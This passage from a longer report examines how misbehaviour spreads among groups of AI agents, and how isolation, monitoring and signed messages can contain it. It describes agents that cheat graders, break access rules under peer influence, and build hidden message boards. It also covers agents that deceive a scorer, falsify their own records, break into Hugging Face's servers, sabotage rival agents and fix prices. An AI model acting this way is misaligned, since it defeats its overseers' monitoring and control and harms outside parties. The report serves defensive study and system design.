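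None of this stopped the cheating, because the objectors had no power to act. Their reports went to a feedback address that nobody read during the run. They could not dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise the agent that submitted it. Prover-rho posted a public warning too late, when, by its own report, all the problems had already been solved with notation tricks. Even an earlier warning would have been risky, since a post that names the method teaches it to agents that had not heard of it.

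The 62 agents that never noticed should not count as resistant, because there is no evidence that the trick reached them. Excluding prover-theta, 37 agents evidently knew about it, and 13 of them (35%) cheated. This is only a rough adoption rate, since some may have found the flaw independently. But it is close to the 0.4 in the calculation above, and it comes from agents with an explicit rule against cheating. The spread ended because the problems ran out. With a longer list, more of the 62 would probably have come across the fakes, and some would have cheated too.

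Paglieri and colleagues argue that a better grader would not solve the problem, because agents that look for flaws would stay ahead of those who repair them. They compare the library to a shared resource such as a fishery, and want its users to have ways to settle disputes and impose graduated penalties. They also stress that the objectors discovered the fraud through the same channels that spread it.

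The Next Web claims that cutting off communication would not have prevented the cheating. That is true of prover-theta, which found the flaw alone, but the agents that copied the trick from the library would have had to discover it themselves. A second check before a proof entered the library would have slowed the copying and still let the objectors talk. The Next Web also reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, so one unusual agent can't explain it.

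### Persuasion and example

The DeepMind agents could see both what their peers did and what they said about it. A test from October 2026 separated the two. Laurmaa's *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* describes the test, which was run by researchers at Check Point, a security company. They put an agent in a finance team and forbade it to open a certain folder. The agent had to write a report that required a file from that folder, so it could obey only by saying that it was stuck and asking for help. Before each step, it read a board with updates from ten teammates. Only the agent under test was a language model. The researchers wrote the teammates' messages in advance, so they could repeat each condition hundreds of times and change one thing at a time.

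Direct persuasion backfired. The agent opened the folder in 33% of runs without it, but in only 11% when teammates insisted that the ban no longer applied, 9% after an argument from costs and benefits, and 17% after a request to return a favour.

Teammates' example had the opposite effect. In these runs, teammates first promised to respect the ban, then posted that they had reconsidered and opened the file. They gave no reasons and asked for nothing. One such reversal raised the rate from 33% to 48%. In the main series, which had a baseline of 44%, four reversals raised it to 74% and eight to 98%.

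These figures suggest that the epidemic formula is too simple, because it gives every contact the same chance of success. If each reversal had an independent chance of tipping an agent that would otherwise hold out, the rise from 44% to 74% would imply a chance of about 17% for each of the first four reversals, and the rise from 74% to 98% would imply about 47% for each of the next four. Reversals seem to reinforce one another, so a behaviour that one agent could not spread alone might still spread once several agents show it at once. An agent that follows a growing majority can also help make that majority harder to reverse.

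In more than 400 violations that followed at least one reversal, the agent never mentioned its teammates as a reason. About 90% of the time it gave no explanation, and otherwise it cited an unverified message that the ban had been lifted. An investigator who read only that agent's log would miss the influence of the others.

That unverified message makes the result harder to interpret. If somebody claims that a ban is over, and eight colleagues who had respected it then open the folder, the claim becomes more believable. The agent may have made an understandable mistake about the rule, rather than followed a crowd it knew was breaking it. Laurmaa offers a related explanation, that a reversal looks like new information while an argument looks like pressure. The researchers had also tuned the scenario so that the agent would break the rule about half the time, and an undecided agent is easy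 to sway. The agent might be much harder to sway on a rule it almost never breaks.

Laurmaa doesn't name the model, and the article ends by recommending a Check Point product that blocks forbidden actions from outside the agent, so there is a commercial reason to find the problem serious. Using scripted teammates is less of a weakness than it seems, because in a follow-up, messages from agents that had really broken the rule had as much influence as the scripted ones. The test still covers only one step of contagion, since the teammates could not respond to what the agent did.

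### Changes in attitude

In a May 2026 study, Chang and colleagues at IBM Research tested whether the other agents an agent interacts with can change its general attitudes. They had language models play three-player versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt, in which each player must choose between cooperating and looking after itself. Each game had five rounds, with a short chat before each decision. Before and after playing, the models answered yes-or-no questionnaires on twelve traits, including agreeableness and Machiavellianism (the readiness to manipulate others).

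In some games, all three players had the same default instructions. In others, one default player faced a benevolent player and a malicious one whose prompt told it to win by any means, including lying. The researchers then repeated the default player's system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a model) before each of its turns. The table shows how the default player's Machiavellianism score changed, in percentage points.

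| Model | All players default | Mixed players | Mixed, prompt repeated | Mixed, prompt and traits repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +6 | +36 | +45 | +4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +14 | +25 | +38 | −2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −9 | −8 | +7 | −19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | +1 | +2 | +1 |

The first column shows the effect of competitive play without a malicious player, so only the difference between the first two columns points to contagion. Averaged over the four antisocial traits, that difference was about 25 points for Llama and 9 for DeepSeek, but no more than 2 for the other two models. Contagion therefore seems to depend heavily on the model, although Chang and colleagues present it as a general risk.

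Repeating the system prompt made things worse for three of the four models and did not help gpt-oss. There was reason to expect a benefit, because models pay less attention to their system prompt as a conversation grows longer. Chang and colleagues attribute the failure to traits that the prompt leaves out, such as a model's ordinary friendliness. A simpler version of this explanation may be that each repetition reminded the model to compete, since the prompt described the default player as "a competitive game player" and did not mention fairness or honesty. The result shows that not every reminder helps, but it is only weak evidence about reminders of an explicit safety rule.

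As a remedy, Chang and colleagues propose adding statements of the model's own earlier attitudes to the prompt, for example that it is important to treat people with kindness. This did better than the prompt alone in 33 of 40 comparisons. But the statements came from the same collection as the questionnaires, so the model had just read sentences very similar to those it then judged. A questionnaire at the end of a ruthless game also measures only a model's self-description in that setting, not whether it would treat a colleague badly in another task.

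Agents that grade one another's work might also pass on their preferences for certain styles of reasoning. Liu tested this in *Contagion Networks* (2026) with three agents that used the same DeepSeek model. One agent compared pairs of answers by another, and a program made the second agent more likely to use whichever style of reasoning had won. The graders shifted the other agents' preferences by 0.202 on average, on a scale where 0 means no change. But when Liu replaced the graders with coin flips, the preferences still shifted by 0.134, and the difference between the two results was not statistically significant (p = 0.18).

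Liu also reports that preferences fade along a chain of agents but build up when every agent grades every other. The threshold for this build-up is weak evidence, because under Liu's formula any fully connected group exceeds it if the agents influence one another at all. More practically, a majority vote of three graders shifted preferences 69% less than a single grader did. Since the three graders had nearly identical tastes, Liu attributes the reduction to averaging rather than diversity.

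### Laboratory groups and deployed ones

DeepMind's swarm is the only one of these experiments in which a bad idea both arose on its own and spread between real agents. In the others, researchers supplied a bad plan, scripted teammates or a malicious player, and tested a single step. None of the experiments measured all the quantities in the epidemic formula in the same group, so nobody can yet use these results to calculate whether a given deployed swarm is above the threshold.

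The experiments also put agents under unusual pressure. DeepMind's platform rewarded whoever finished first, Check Point's agent could not complete its task without breaking a rule, and Chang and colleagues told their players to compete. Agents in ordinary office work may meet such conditions less often, but they do sometimes meet them. One of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 wrote "task impossible, peers doing it", although this happened during a test of the agents' abilities and not in a customer's business.

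Deployed groups may also mix models from several developers, while DeepMind's agents were all copies of one model. A mixture could slow the spread, because some models resist better than others. But deployed agents often keep memories for months, so other agents have more time to read a bad entry. People can also step in, which nobody did at DeepMind, but there they would have had less than half an hour to do so.

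Testing each agent alone does not show that the group is safe. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that a group may lack safety properties that all its members have. For example, an agent that never invents shortcuts will pass a test on its own but may still copy a shortcut from another agent.

In a real incident, it can be hard to tell whether agents copied one another, because instances of one model that face the same obstacle may all find the same way round it. Wu and colleagues raise this possibility for the OpenAI agents that gathered on shared message boards. Those agents might have had common inputs or found the boards independently. Cutting the channels between agents stops copying but does not fix a weakness they all share, so an operator needs to know which of the two occurred. That requires a record of what each agent had read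 before each action. Laurmaa recommends keeping one, since an agent's own explanation may not mention its peers.

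## Isolating agents from one another and from outside systems

To stop agents from copying one another, an operator has to find every route between them, including those nobody intended as routes. The usual tool is a sandbox, a restricted computing environment in which an agent runs its commands. Software outside the agent enforces the limits, so they don't depend on whether the agent chooses to obey. Check Point's agent often entered the forbidden folder despite a written rule, but it couldn't have done so from a sandbox that left the folder out.

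### What a sandbox separates

An operator can run each agent in its own container or its own virtual machine. An agent in a container has a private view of the disk and can't see programs running in other containers, while a virtual machine has its own complete operating system. Containers start faster and cost less, but all the containers on one host share the core of its operating system, so a flaw there can expose them all. After the July 2026 incident described below, OpenAI required all workloads in the affected research environment to run in small virtual machines.

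Running agents on separate machines does little to isolate them if they all write to the same folder. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which coding agents that had learned during training to game their tests passed the behavior to clean agents through code and shared memory. The source agents ran on small open models and still influenced stronger commercial ones, so using a better model does not prevent this. The safest arrangement gives each agent a read-only copy of whatever it needs and a private place for its results that only the aggregator can read. If agents must build on one another's work, the operator can let each write only to its own area and check new material before the others see it.

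Memory can carry instructions even from an agent to its own later self. When an agent's context fills up, it may write a summary and continue from that. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) describes a case from OpenAI in which an agent put instructions into such a summary, including instructions to conceal information, and its successor partly followed them. A fresh container doesn't prevent this if the operator's software copies the summary into it. Storing the original instructions where the agent can't rewrite them helps, although the successor still sees the new ones too.

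For network access, the safe default is to block everything except a short list of approved destinations, called an allow-list. An allow-list controls where an agent connects, but not what it does there. The OpenAI agents on the German wiki, which were meant only to read, used the site as a message board for about two months, according to Fortune (2026). Volunteers have kept finding other sites where agents gathered, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). The Cooperative AI Foundation cites a report by the UK AI Security Institute that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated across test runs through public code repositories, and used accounts that other agents had created.

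If a task needs only known material, a copy that the operator fetched in advance is safer than live access. Services run by another company pose a further risk, because an error or compromise can arrive from that company's agents by a route that the operator can neither see nor control (*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026).

Credentials determine what an agent may do once it has connected. An agent that installs software needs permission to download packages, not to add or change them. Each agent should also have its own credential that expires when its run ends. The operator can then see which agent did what and revoke one agent's access without stopping the others.

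Logs should be kept outside the sandbox, because an agent that takes over the sandbox also controls any recording program inside it. A network gateway or tool server elsewhere can record the same events independently, and comparing its record with the one made inside the sandbox may reveal gaps. Agents also shouldn't be able to read one another's logs, because they could use them to pass messages.

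### A message board in a package repository

OpenAI's test environment already followed much of this advice. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, each run had its own container, and the limits on its network access were separate from the container. But many runs used the same credential to install software from the same package repository, a self-hosted copy of the commercial product Artifactory. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) point out in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that Artifactory does not hide one user's activity from another.

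The message board began almost by accident. On 8 May, during training, an agent that couldn't reach the files its task required probed the repository and happened to leave a file there. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note asking others to upload it. The next day, more agents found such notes and started to write their own. The shared credential already allowed them to write to the repository, so they didn't have to break into anything. By 26 May, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the repository.

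OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents that were using the repository as a message board, and advised that the test could continue. By then, agents had gained administrator access to the repository. Their heavy use brought the repository down on 4 July. OpenAI withdrew the shared credential from new runs, blocked the known weaknesses and rebuilt the repository, which erased the messages.

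Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new board. The repository still accepted some entries without a credential. Many of these agents ran on an unreleased research model trained while the earlier board existed. OpenAI found that the more serious forms of unauthorised communication had increased during one of the training runs that produced this model, and deleting the old messages did not reverse that change. The Cooperative AI Foundation writes that OpenAI cleared the first board without detecting it. OpenAI says instead that staff had seen the board, but that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know of it or grasp its importance.

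In the July test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret string. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what its models could do, and it launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. The 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and some tasks are impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

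The main board opened late on 8 July with a request for help on an impossible task. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out how to produce the secret strings without doing the tasks, but they believed an automated scorer would read their records and reject strings obtained that way, and hundreds of them tried to deceive it. One agent with an unusually large budget issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. When agents were nearly out of budget, others recruited them for experiments likely to ruin the recruits' own tasks.

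The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of this work. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that somebody had exposed on the internet, and posted them on the board. Early the next day, it found a way to read data from the company's servers. About 20% of the agents then on the board were taking part in the attack. After another agent did the same and posted its method, participation rose above 90%. In all, about 700 agents took part. They ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

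Many of the agents recognised that this was outside their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and carried on. The effort was also pointless, because OpenAI's scorer never made the check the agents feared, and they could have received full marks by submitting the strings days earlier.

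A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, having reported it to law enforcement but not knowing who was responsible. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only on 20 July. Meanwhile, its agents had begun attacking OpenAI's internal systems. Some regained administrator access to the repository by using material that earlier agents had left in a part of it that anyone could read, so agents could help later ones through the repository without running at the same time.

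Some of the barriers worked for a while. An agent that had taken over the virtual machine around its sandbox still couldn't reach the internet directly, because the network controls were outside that machine. It got out through the repository, which had its own internet access so that it could fetch packages. The repository had also become a channel between the agents.

OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from these sandboxes. It is also adding a second layer of network controls, independent of the sandbox, and more monitoring of the models' written reasoning. According to OpenAI, its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI had used the investigation to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so while the monitor would plausibly catch a repeat of the same incident, the claim is much weaker evidence that it would catch an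 unfamiliar one.

### How far to trust the account

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on the period from 7 to 13 July. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the earlier message boards in training, the later attack on OpenAI's systems and the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. The explanation of why isolation failed therefore relies largely on OpenAI's own account. OpenAI paid them no fee but gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000, and could remove non-public information from their report. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions other than the removals they mark.

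Wijk and colleagues worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the board or the intrusion. They estimate that these transcripts cover the agents behind well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. The sample therefore suits a study of the board, but it reveals little about the tens of thousands of agents that never found it, so it can't show how often an isolated agent looks for others.

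The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read. Wijk and colleagues left much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and the researchers couldn't rule out that it misled them. The total message count is more reliable than the accounts of agents' motives because it can be checked against the board's contents.

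Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts they read. All the cases they saw were small, obvious tests, though they may have missed subtler ones. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Both findings can be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts, which would be a good argument for keeping logs out of agents' reach. If they are the same records, OpenAI's claim is hard to accept.

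### Three agents and one server

Agents can also harm one another without contagion when they need the same machine. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a test with three copies of the same Claude model. Each had its own virtual machine, but all three had to work on a fourth to translate the same Python program. Anthropic gave each copy a different target language and didn't tell it about the other copies.

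Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model, and every model soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. Agents disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed competing programs, and disguised their own code as a rival's. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes either ended with one agent shutting the others out or never settled. More capable models were not reliably gentler along the way, since Mythos models often locked out their rivals before negotiating.

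Separate virtual machines couldn't prevent this fight, because the agents were fighting over the one machine they shared. Tighter permissions on that machine would have limited the damage. One agent noted that it had full control of the server and could take away the others' access, a power no agent needs to translate a program. But tighter permissions wouldn't have shown which language the operator wanted. The agents that reached a truce did so by recognising that their instructions conflicted, leaving one another messages and asking for a person to step in. If they had been unable to communicate, they might have kept fighting.

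In another of Anthropic's tests, agents managed jobs for a shared system with limited capacity but couldn't coordinate. They flooded the system with requests, and in one run it received 2.4 million and accepted 117.

### Closed channels or monitored ones

In the epidemic model of Wu and colleagues, a bad plan can't spread if it never reaches another agent, which is the argument for closing channels between agents. Paglieri and colleagues, who ran DeepMind's swarm, instead want platforms to provide "explicit, transparent, and auditable" channels that both people and agents can inspect. Clark, who quotes them, adds that without such channels agents tend to improvise their own, as they did with OpenAI's repository and the German wiki.

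The Hugging Face attack supports closing the channels between agents, but only if they really are closed. According to Wijk and colleagues, the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent probably couldn't have reached alone. Participation rose sharply after agents posted a success that would otherwise have stayed in one sandbox. But OpenAI had intended to keep these agents apart from the start. It erased their message board by rebuilding the repository, and they were communicating again within two days.

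Closing the direct channels between agents may leave indirect ones. Anthropic had three to eight agents set prices in a simulated market. Given a private channel, the agents began to collude almost immediately. When the researchers removed all direct channels, the agents still used the public list of offers to match one another's prices to the penny.

Clark's point about improvised channels only partly fits the incident. Agents without an official channel did build one, but about 1,200 out of tens of thousands used it, and most of the tasks they discussed had never been completed in any earlier attempt. The Cooperative AI Foundation notes that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. These agents mainly lacked a way out of a hopeless task, which a monitored chat room would not have given them.

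OpenAI's explanation also complicates the case for giving agents legitimate channels. OpenAI trains some models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and believes the habit carried over to settings without the tool. If so, legitimate channels in training can teach agents to look for illegitimate ones later. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate this, so it remains OpenAI's hypothesis.

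A channel that can be monitored is of little use until someone monitors it. In DeepMind's swarm, nobody read the agents' complaints until the run was over. At OpenAI, staff noticed activity on the improvised board in late May and again in June, but the tests continued. Neither group had a person who was both reading the messages and ready to stop the run.

Open channels give honest agents a chance to object. According to tbreak, a technology news site, Paglieri and colleagues contrast their swarm with recent cases in which agents coordinated through hidden channels with little dissent. In DeepMind's swarm, most of the agents that evidently knew about the cheating objected to it. On OpenAI's board, more than 90% of the 533 agents active during the attack took part, though OpenAI says some agents refused to join, one rejected a plan to email a dataset's owner, and a few tried to stop the transfer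 of private data. The two groups used different models and faced different pressures, so the openness of the channels may not explain the difference.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) offers more direct evidence on warnings, from teams of agents that built on one another's work. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, but many agents still cheated, even though an AI reviewer rejected nearly every attempt. An open channel between agents therefore gives some protection, but not enough to replace limits on what agents can do.

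Isolation also stops agents from sharing findings, which can help them discover things they would miss separately. Anthropic gave 45 agents a forum and asked them to look for security flaws in 15 software projects. They found 266, while agents that worked separately found 21. The gap is less impressive than it looks, because the group processed about four times as much text and could search parts of the projects that the separate agents weren't told to examine. In the parts that both searched, the cost per flaw was similar. But the two methods had only 12 flaws in common, so an operator who ruled out communication would have missed most of what the group found.

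The choice should depend on whether the agents need one another to do the task. Agents in separate test runs don't, so the operator should close every route it can find between them. Agents working on the same program should have a single channel that the operator records and somebody reads while the work is under way. Both kinds of agent also need a way to tell a person that their task is broken, and to stop without a penalty. OpenAI is now extending its training to reward models for doing this. Unsolved tasks dominated the July board, so this may do as much to keep agents apart as another network rule.

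### A checklist for shared services

For every service that more than one agent can reach, the operator needs to know whether one agent can write something that another can read. Documentation describes only the intended uses, so the operator should test this with two ordinary sandboxes and repeat the test after every rebuild. If the test finds such a channel and the task requires it, somebody has to watch it. Otherwise, the operator should remove the write access or give each agent a separate copy of the service.

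- **Package repositories and caches:** Can an agent that only installs software also leave an entry, with or without a credential? Can other agents see what it requested?
- **Files, code and databases:** Can an agent change anything that another agent will open or run before somebody has checked it?
- **Memory and summaries:** Can text from one agent, or from an earlier run, enter another agent's context?
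- **Web access:** Can a request that is meant only to read leave a trace on an outside site or in a shared cache?
- **Accounts and credentials:** Can an agent use an account that another agent created, or a credential that another agent found?
- **Logs, queues and scoreboards:** Can an agent read entries that another agent caused, or alter the record of its own actions?

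## Signing messages and verifying who sent them

During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent treated a peer's "GO" as permission to run unauthorised code. In Check Point's test, the agent sometimes justified opening the forbidden folder by citing an unverified message that the ban had ended. An agent that reads plain text from a shared board can't tell an operator's decision from a peer's guess, because anyone who can write there can put any name on a message. A digital signature ties a message to a key, so software outside the language model can check who sent it before the agent reads it.

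### How a signature works

Each agent has two keys, which are long, mathematically related numbers. The agent's software keeps the secret key, and anyone may have the public key. To sign a report, the software computes a hash, a short value calculated from the text that changes completely if a single character changes. It then combines the hash with the secret key to produce the signature. Anyone with the text, the signature and the public key can check that the signature matches the other two. There is no known practical way to forge a signature from a sound modern scheme without the secret key.

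A much weaker scheme can be enough if the only danger is accidental error. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) gives an example in which the signer multiplies the message by a secret odd number and keeps the remainder after division by a power of two. If the secret is 5 and the divisor is 16, the signature on the message 3 is 15. With realistically large numbers, an agent that malfunctions at random will almost never produce a valid signature. But an attacker who sees the message 3 and the signature 15 can work out that the secret is 5 and then sign anything, so the scheme would not protect a group against compromised agents.

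Some systems use message authentication codes, where the sender and receiver share one secret key. These are faster to compute than digital signatures, but the receiver could have produced any code it checks, so a code can't prove to a third party which of them wrote the message.

The secret key should never be in the language model's context, since anything there can end up in the model's output. A separate signing program should hold the key. That program can also fill in the sender's name and the round number, so the model controls only the content.

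### The fields of a signed report

Suppose agent 4 is one of the nine agents that score a plan. Its report for the third round could look like this:

| Field | Example | What it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | agent 4 | votes from strangers; double voting |
| Task | review of plan 118 | reuse of the report for another plan |
| Round number | 3 | reuse of an old report; double voting |
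| Hash of the previous message | fingerprint of agent 4's report from round 2 | unnoticed removal or replacement of earlier reports |
| Content | score of 0.58, with reasons | |
| Signature | computed over all the fields above | forgery, alteration and later denial |

A signature alone doesn't stop a replay attack, in which an attacker resends a genuine message. If agent 4 gave a sound plan 0.80 yesterday, an attacker could resubmit that report today in support of a bad plan, and the signature would still be valid. Lamport and colleagues therefore attach a sequence number to each value. The task and round number serve the same purpose here.

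**Double voting.** The aggregator accepts one report per agent per round. Two different reports from agent 4 for round 3, both with valid signatures, are evidence that something is wrong. *Multi-Source Corroboration for AI Agent Discovery* (Chandra, 2026) applies this rule to the descriptions that agents publish of themselves, and attributes such a conflict to a stolen key or a misbehaving agent. An honest agent that uses a language model can also cause a conflict if it restarts in the middle of a round, because it may score the same plan 0.58 the first time and 0.61 the second. The signing program should therefore store the first report, send it again if the agent restarts, and refuse to sign another for the same round.

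An agent's operator can't credibly deny that the agent sent a signed report unless someone else had the key. If many agents share a key, a signature shows only that one of them sent the message. OpenAI's test runs, for example, shared one repository credential.

**Missing reports.** Each report includes a hash of the agent's previous report, so if someone deletes agent 4's report from round 2, its next report will contain the hash of a message that nobody can produce. Deleting the latest report leaves no such trace, so the aggregator also needs a list of expected reporters and a deadline. With that list, the aggregator in the earlier example would have noticed that the compromised relay had dropped one of eight scores and could have requested it by another route.

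### Checking the aggregator

Signed reports also let others check the aggregator. It can publish the list of expected agents, the signed reports it received and the rule it applied, so anyone can recompute the result. A dishonest aggregator can't invent a score for agent 4, because it lacks agent 4's key, but it could still leave out agent 4's report and claim that it never arrived. To prevent this, the aggregator can sign a receipt for each report, which the agent's software keeps. A dishonest aggregator could also show different readers different sets of reports, so readers need to compare what they received or use a common log.

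An operator can instead require several agents to co-sign the result. *Swarm Contract* (Yang, 2024) proposes this for agents that run in secure hardware, a protected part of a processor that isolates their keys and memory from the rest of the machine. Yang's example is a sale of 10,000 identical digital tokens. Each agent sorts the bids, takes the 10,000th highest as the price, and compares its list with the others'. If the lists match, the agents jointly sign the transaction that distributes the tokens and pays the refunds; otherwise they check the data again.

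If a result needs $m$ signatures from $n$ agents, an attacker needs $m$ keys to approve a false one, and $n-m+1$ agents can block a true one by staying silent. With three agents and two required signatures, both numbers are two. Requiring all three signatures makes a false approval harder, but one silent agent can then block any result.

Yang's method suits the token sale because sorting bids has one correct answer. Nine language models that judge a plan will rarely produce identical scores, so they should co-sign the calculation made from their published scores. Yang reports no experiments. Yang also envisions "sovereign" agents that own their code and money and that no single outsider can change. This is a poor fit for an operator who may need to shut one down, so the operator should keep the power to revoke each agent's key.

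Publishing every report conflicts with methods that compute a total without revealing the individual inputs. In a common version, each pair of agents agrees on a random number, which one adds to its score and the other subtracts from its own. The random numbers cancel in the sum. In the nine-agent example, the aggregator would learn that the scores add up to 6.18 and average 0.687, but it couldn't see that two of them were 1.00, compute the median or look for outliers. Agents can prove that a hidden score lies between 0 and 1, but a score of 1.00 passes that test.

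Revealing the totals of small groups is a compromise. If both bad agents were in a group with the honest agent that reported 0.60, their group would average 0.87 and stand out, though the honest agent would come under suspicion too. A company that runs all nine agents has little reason to hide their scores from its own aggregator, so the conflict is more serious when the agents belong to different companies.

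### Three parties and one traitor

Signatures also help when an agent tells different peers different things. Lamport and colleagues describe a general who sends an order to lieutenants, where the general or any of the lieutenants may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the general is loyal, it must be the one the general sent.

In a swarm, the general could be a coordinator, A, that tells two workers, B and C, either to release a program or to wait. Suppose C is the traitor. A tells both workers to release, but C tells B, "A told me to wait." B must release, because A is loyal. Now suppose A is the traitor, and tells B to release and C to wait. C truthfully tells B, "A told me to wait." B has received the same messages as in the first case, so it must release here too. By the same reasoning, C must follow the order it received from A and wait. The two loyal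 workers then act differently, so no procedure based on unsigned messages can work for three parties if one may be a traitor.

With a fourth party, the workers can outvote a liar. Each of the three workers tells the others what it heard from A, then goes with the majority value. If A is loyal and one worker lies, the other two each have two correct values and one false one. If A is the traitor, the three loyal workers all have the same set of values, so they make the same choice.

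Lamport and colleagues extend the three-party result to larger groups. Suppose some procedure let six agents tolerate two traitors. Three parties could then run it by simulating two agents each. If one party were a traitor, only its two simulated agents would be bad, so the procedure would still work. But three parties can't tolerate a traitor, so no such procedure exists. The same argument rules out tolerating $m$ traitors among $3m$ agents, which is why more than two thirds must be loyal. The limit also holds when the agents need only approximate agreement, such as on a time within ten minutes. Lamport and colleagues caution that informal arguments about such procedures often go wrong, and refer readers to a rigorous proof in an earlier paper.

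Signatures let B tell its two situations apart. A signs its order, and each worker passes the signed order on. If C is the traitor, it can't forge A's signature on an order to wait, so B sees only the order to release and follows it. If A is the traitor and signs both orders, B and C exchange them and both have proof that A contradicted itself. They can then apply a rule fixed in advance, such as waiting whenever the orders conflict.

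Lamport and colleagues show that signed messages let loyal agents agree on what a sender said, however many traitors there are. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) gives a stricter requirement of $2n+1$ processors for $n$ faulty ones. The stricter requirement matters when every agent votes, because loyal agents must then be in the majority to keep the traitors from deciding the outcome. By that rule, signatures raise the number of traitors that a group of nine agents can tolerate from two to four, although how much harm those four can do to an average depends on how the aggregator combines the scores.

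In the nine-agent example, the two bad agents could split the group by sending 1.00 to some peers and 0.00 to others. If every score is signed, the honest agents can compare the scores they received and see that both bad agents signed conflicting ones. Without those two agents' scores, the average is 0.597, and everyone stops.

Comparing messages requires a connection between honest agents that no traitor controls. This is compatible with the advice to close channels between agents, because the language models themselves don't need to exchange text. Their signing programs can exchange hashes and signatures in a fixed format that leaves no room for free text, or a separate log can collect them. The number of messages grows quickly with the number of traitors the group must tolerate. The procedure of Lamport and colleagues can need $8\times7\times6=336$ messages for one sender's value among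 nine agents with up to two traitors, though agents can combine many of these.

### Agent cards

The most widely supported use of signatures among agents so far, in the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), covers less than the signed report above. A2A is an open standard for communication between agents from different developers. Google launched it in April 2025, and the first stable version followed in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, where development continues. Each A2A agent publishes an agent card, a file with its name, provider, address, skills and login requirements. Other agents use the card to decide where to send work.

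A false card can therefore redirect a whole stream of tasks. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes two attacks that security researchers have identified. In one, the attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address. In the other, the attacker hides instructions in a card's descriptions or example prompts, which then enter the language model of the agent reading the card.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* allows a provider to sign its card but doesn't require it. The provider's software first puts the card into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no unnecessary spaces. Otherwise two programs could write the same card in different ways, and a genuine signature would fail. The signature comes with the name of the algorithm and an identifier for the key. The client finds the public key, puts the card it received into the same standard form, and checks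 the signature.

The specification recommends, but does not require, that clients verify at least one signature before they trust a card. In AG2, a framework for building agents, developers have to turn on signing and checking separately, according to AG2's *Card Signing*. A provider can therefore sign every card without any of its clients checking the signatures.

A fake card can also pass the signature check. The signature may come with a web address where the client can fetch the public key, so an attacker can sign a fake card with a new key and supply that key's address. To prevent this, the client needs its own list of keys that belong to providers it trusts, which the specification permits but doesn't require. The Agentic AI Foundation and the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* both describe signed cards as a means of identity verification. Ghumare, writing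 for the Agentic AI Foundation, is more careful, saying that a signature protects the card from alteration but the client must decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key.

Even a genuine card doesn't show that the agent presenting it owns it, since anyone can copy a public file. The client can test ownership by sending a fresh random number for the agent to sign with its secret key. An IETF draft on agent cards calls this proof "key binding". The card's signature also doesn't cover the reports the agent sends later. Agents can sign individual web messages using HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard, but the standard doesn't specify how the receiver gets the right public key, as another IETF draft points out.

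### Registries

A registry can fill that gap by recording which key belongs to which agent. *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025), a proposal from May of that year, divides the work between two bodies. A registration authority checks who is applying and handles renewals and revocations, while a certificate authority issues certificates, which are signed statements that link a name to a key. The second version, the Internet-Draft *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (2026), ties each agent to an internet domain. The registration authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, issues a certificate for a particular version of the agent, and records every change in a log that allows additions but no deletions.

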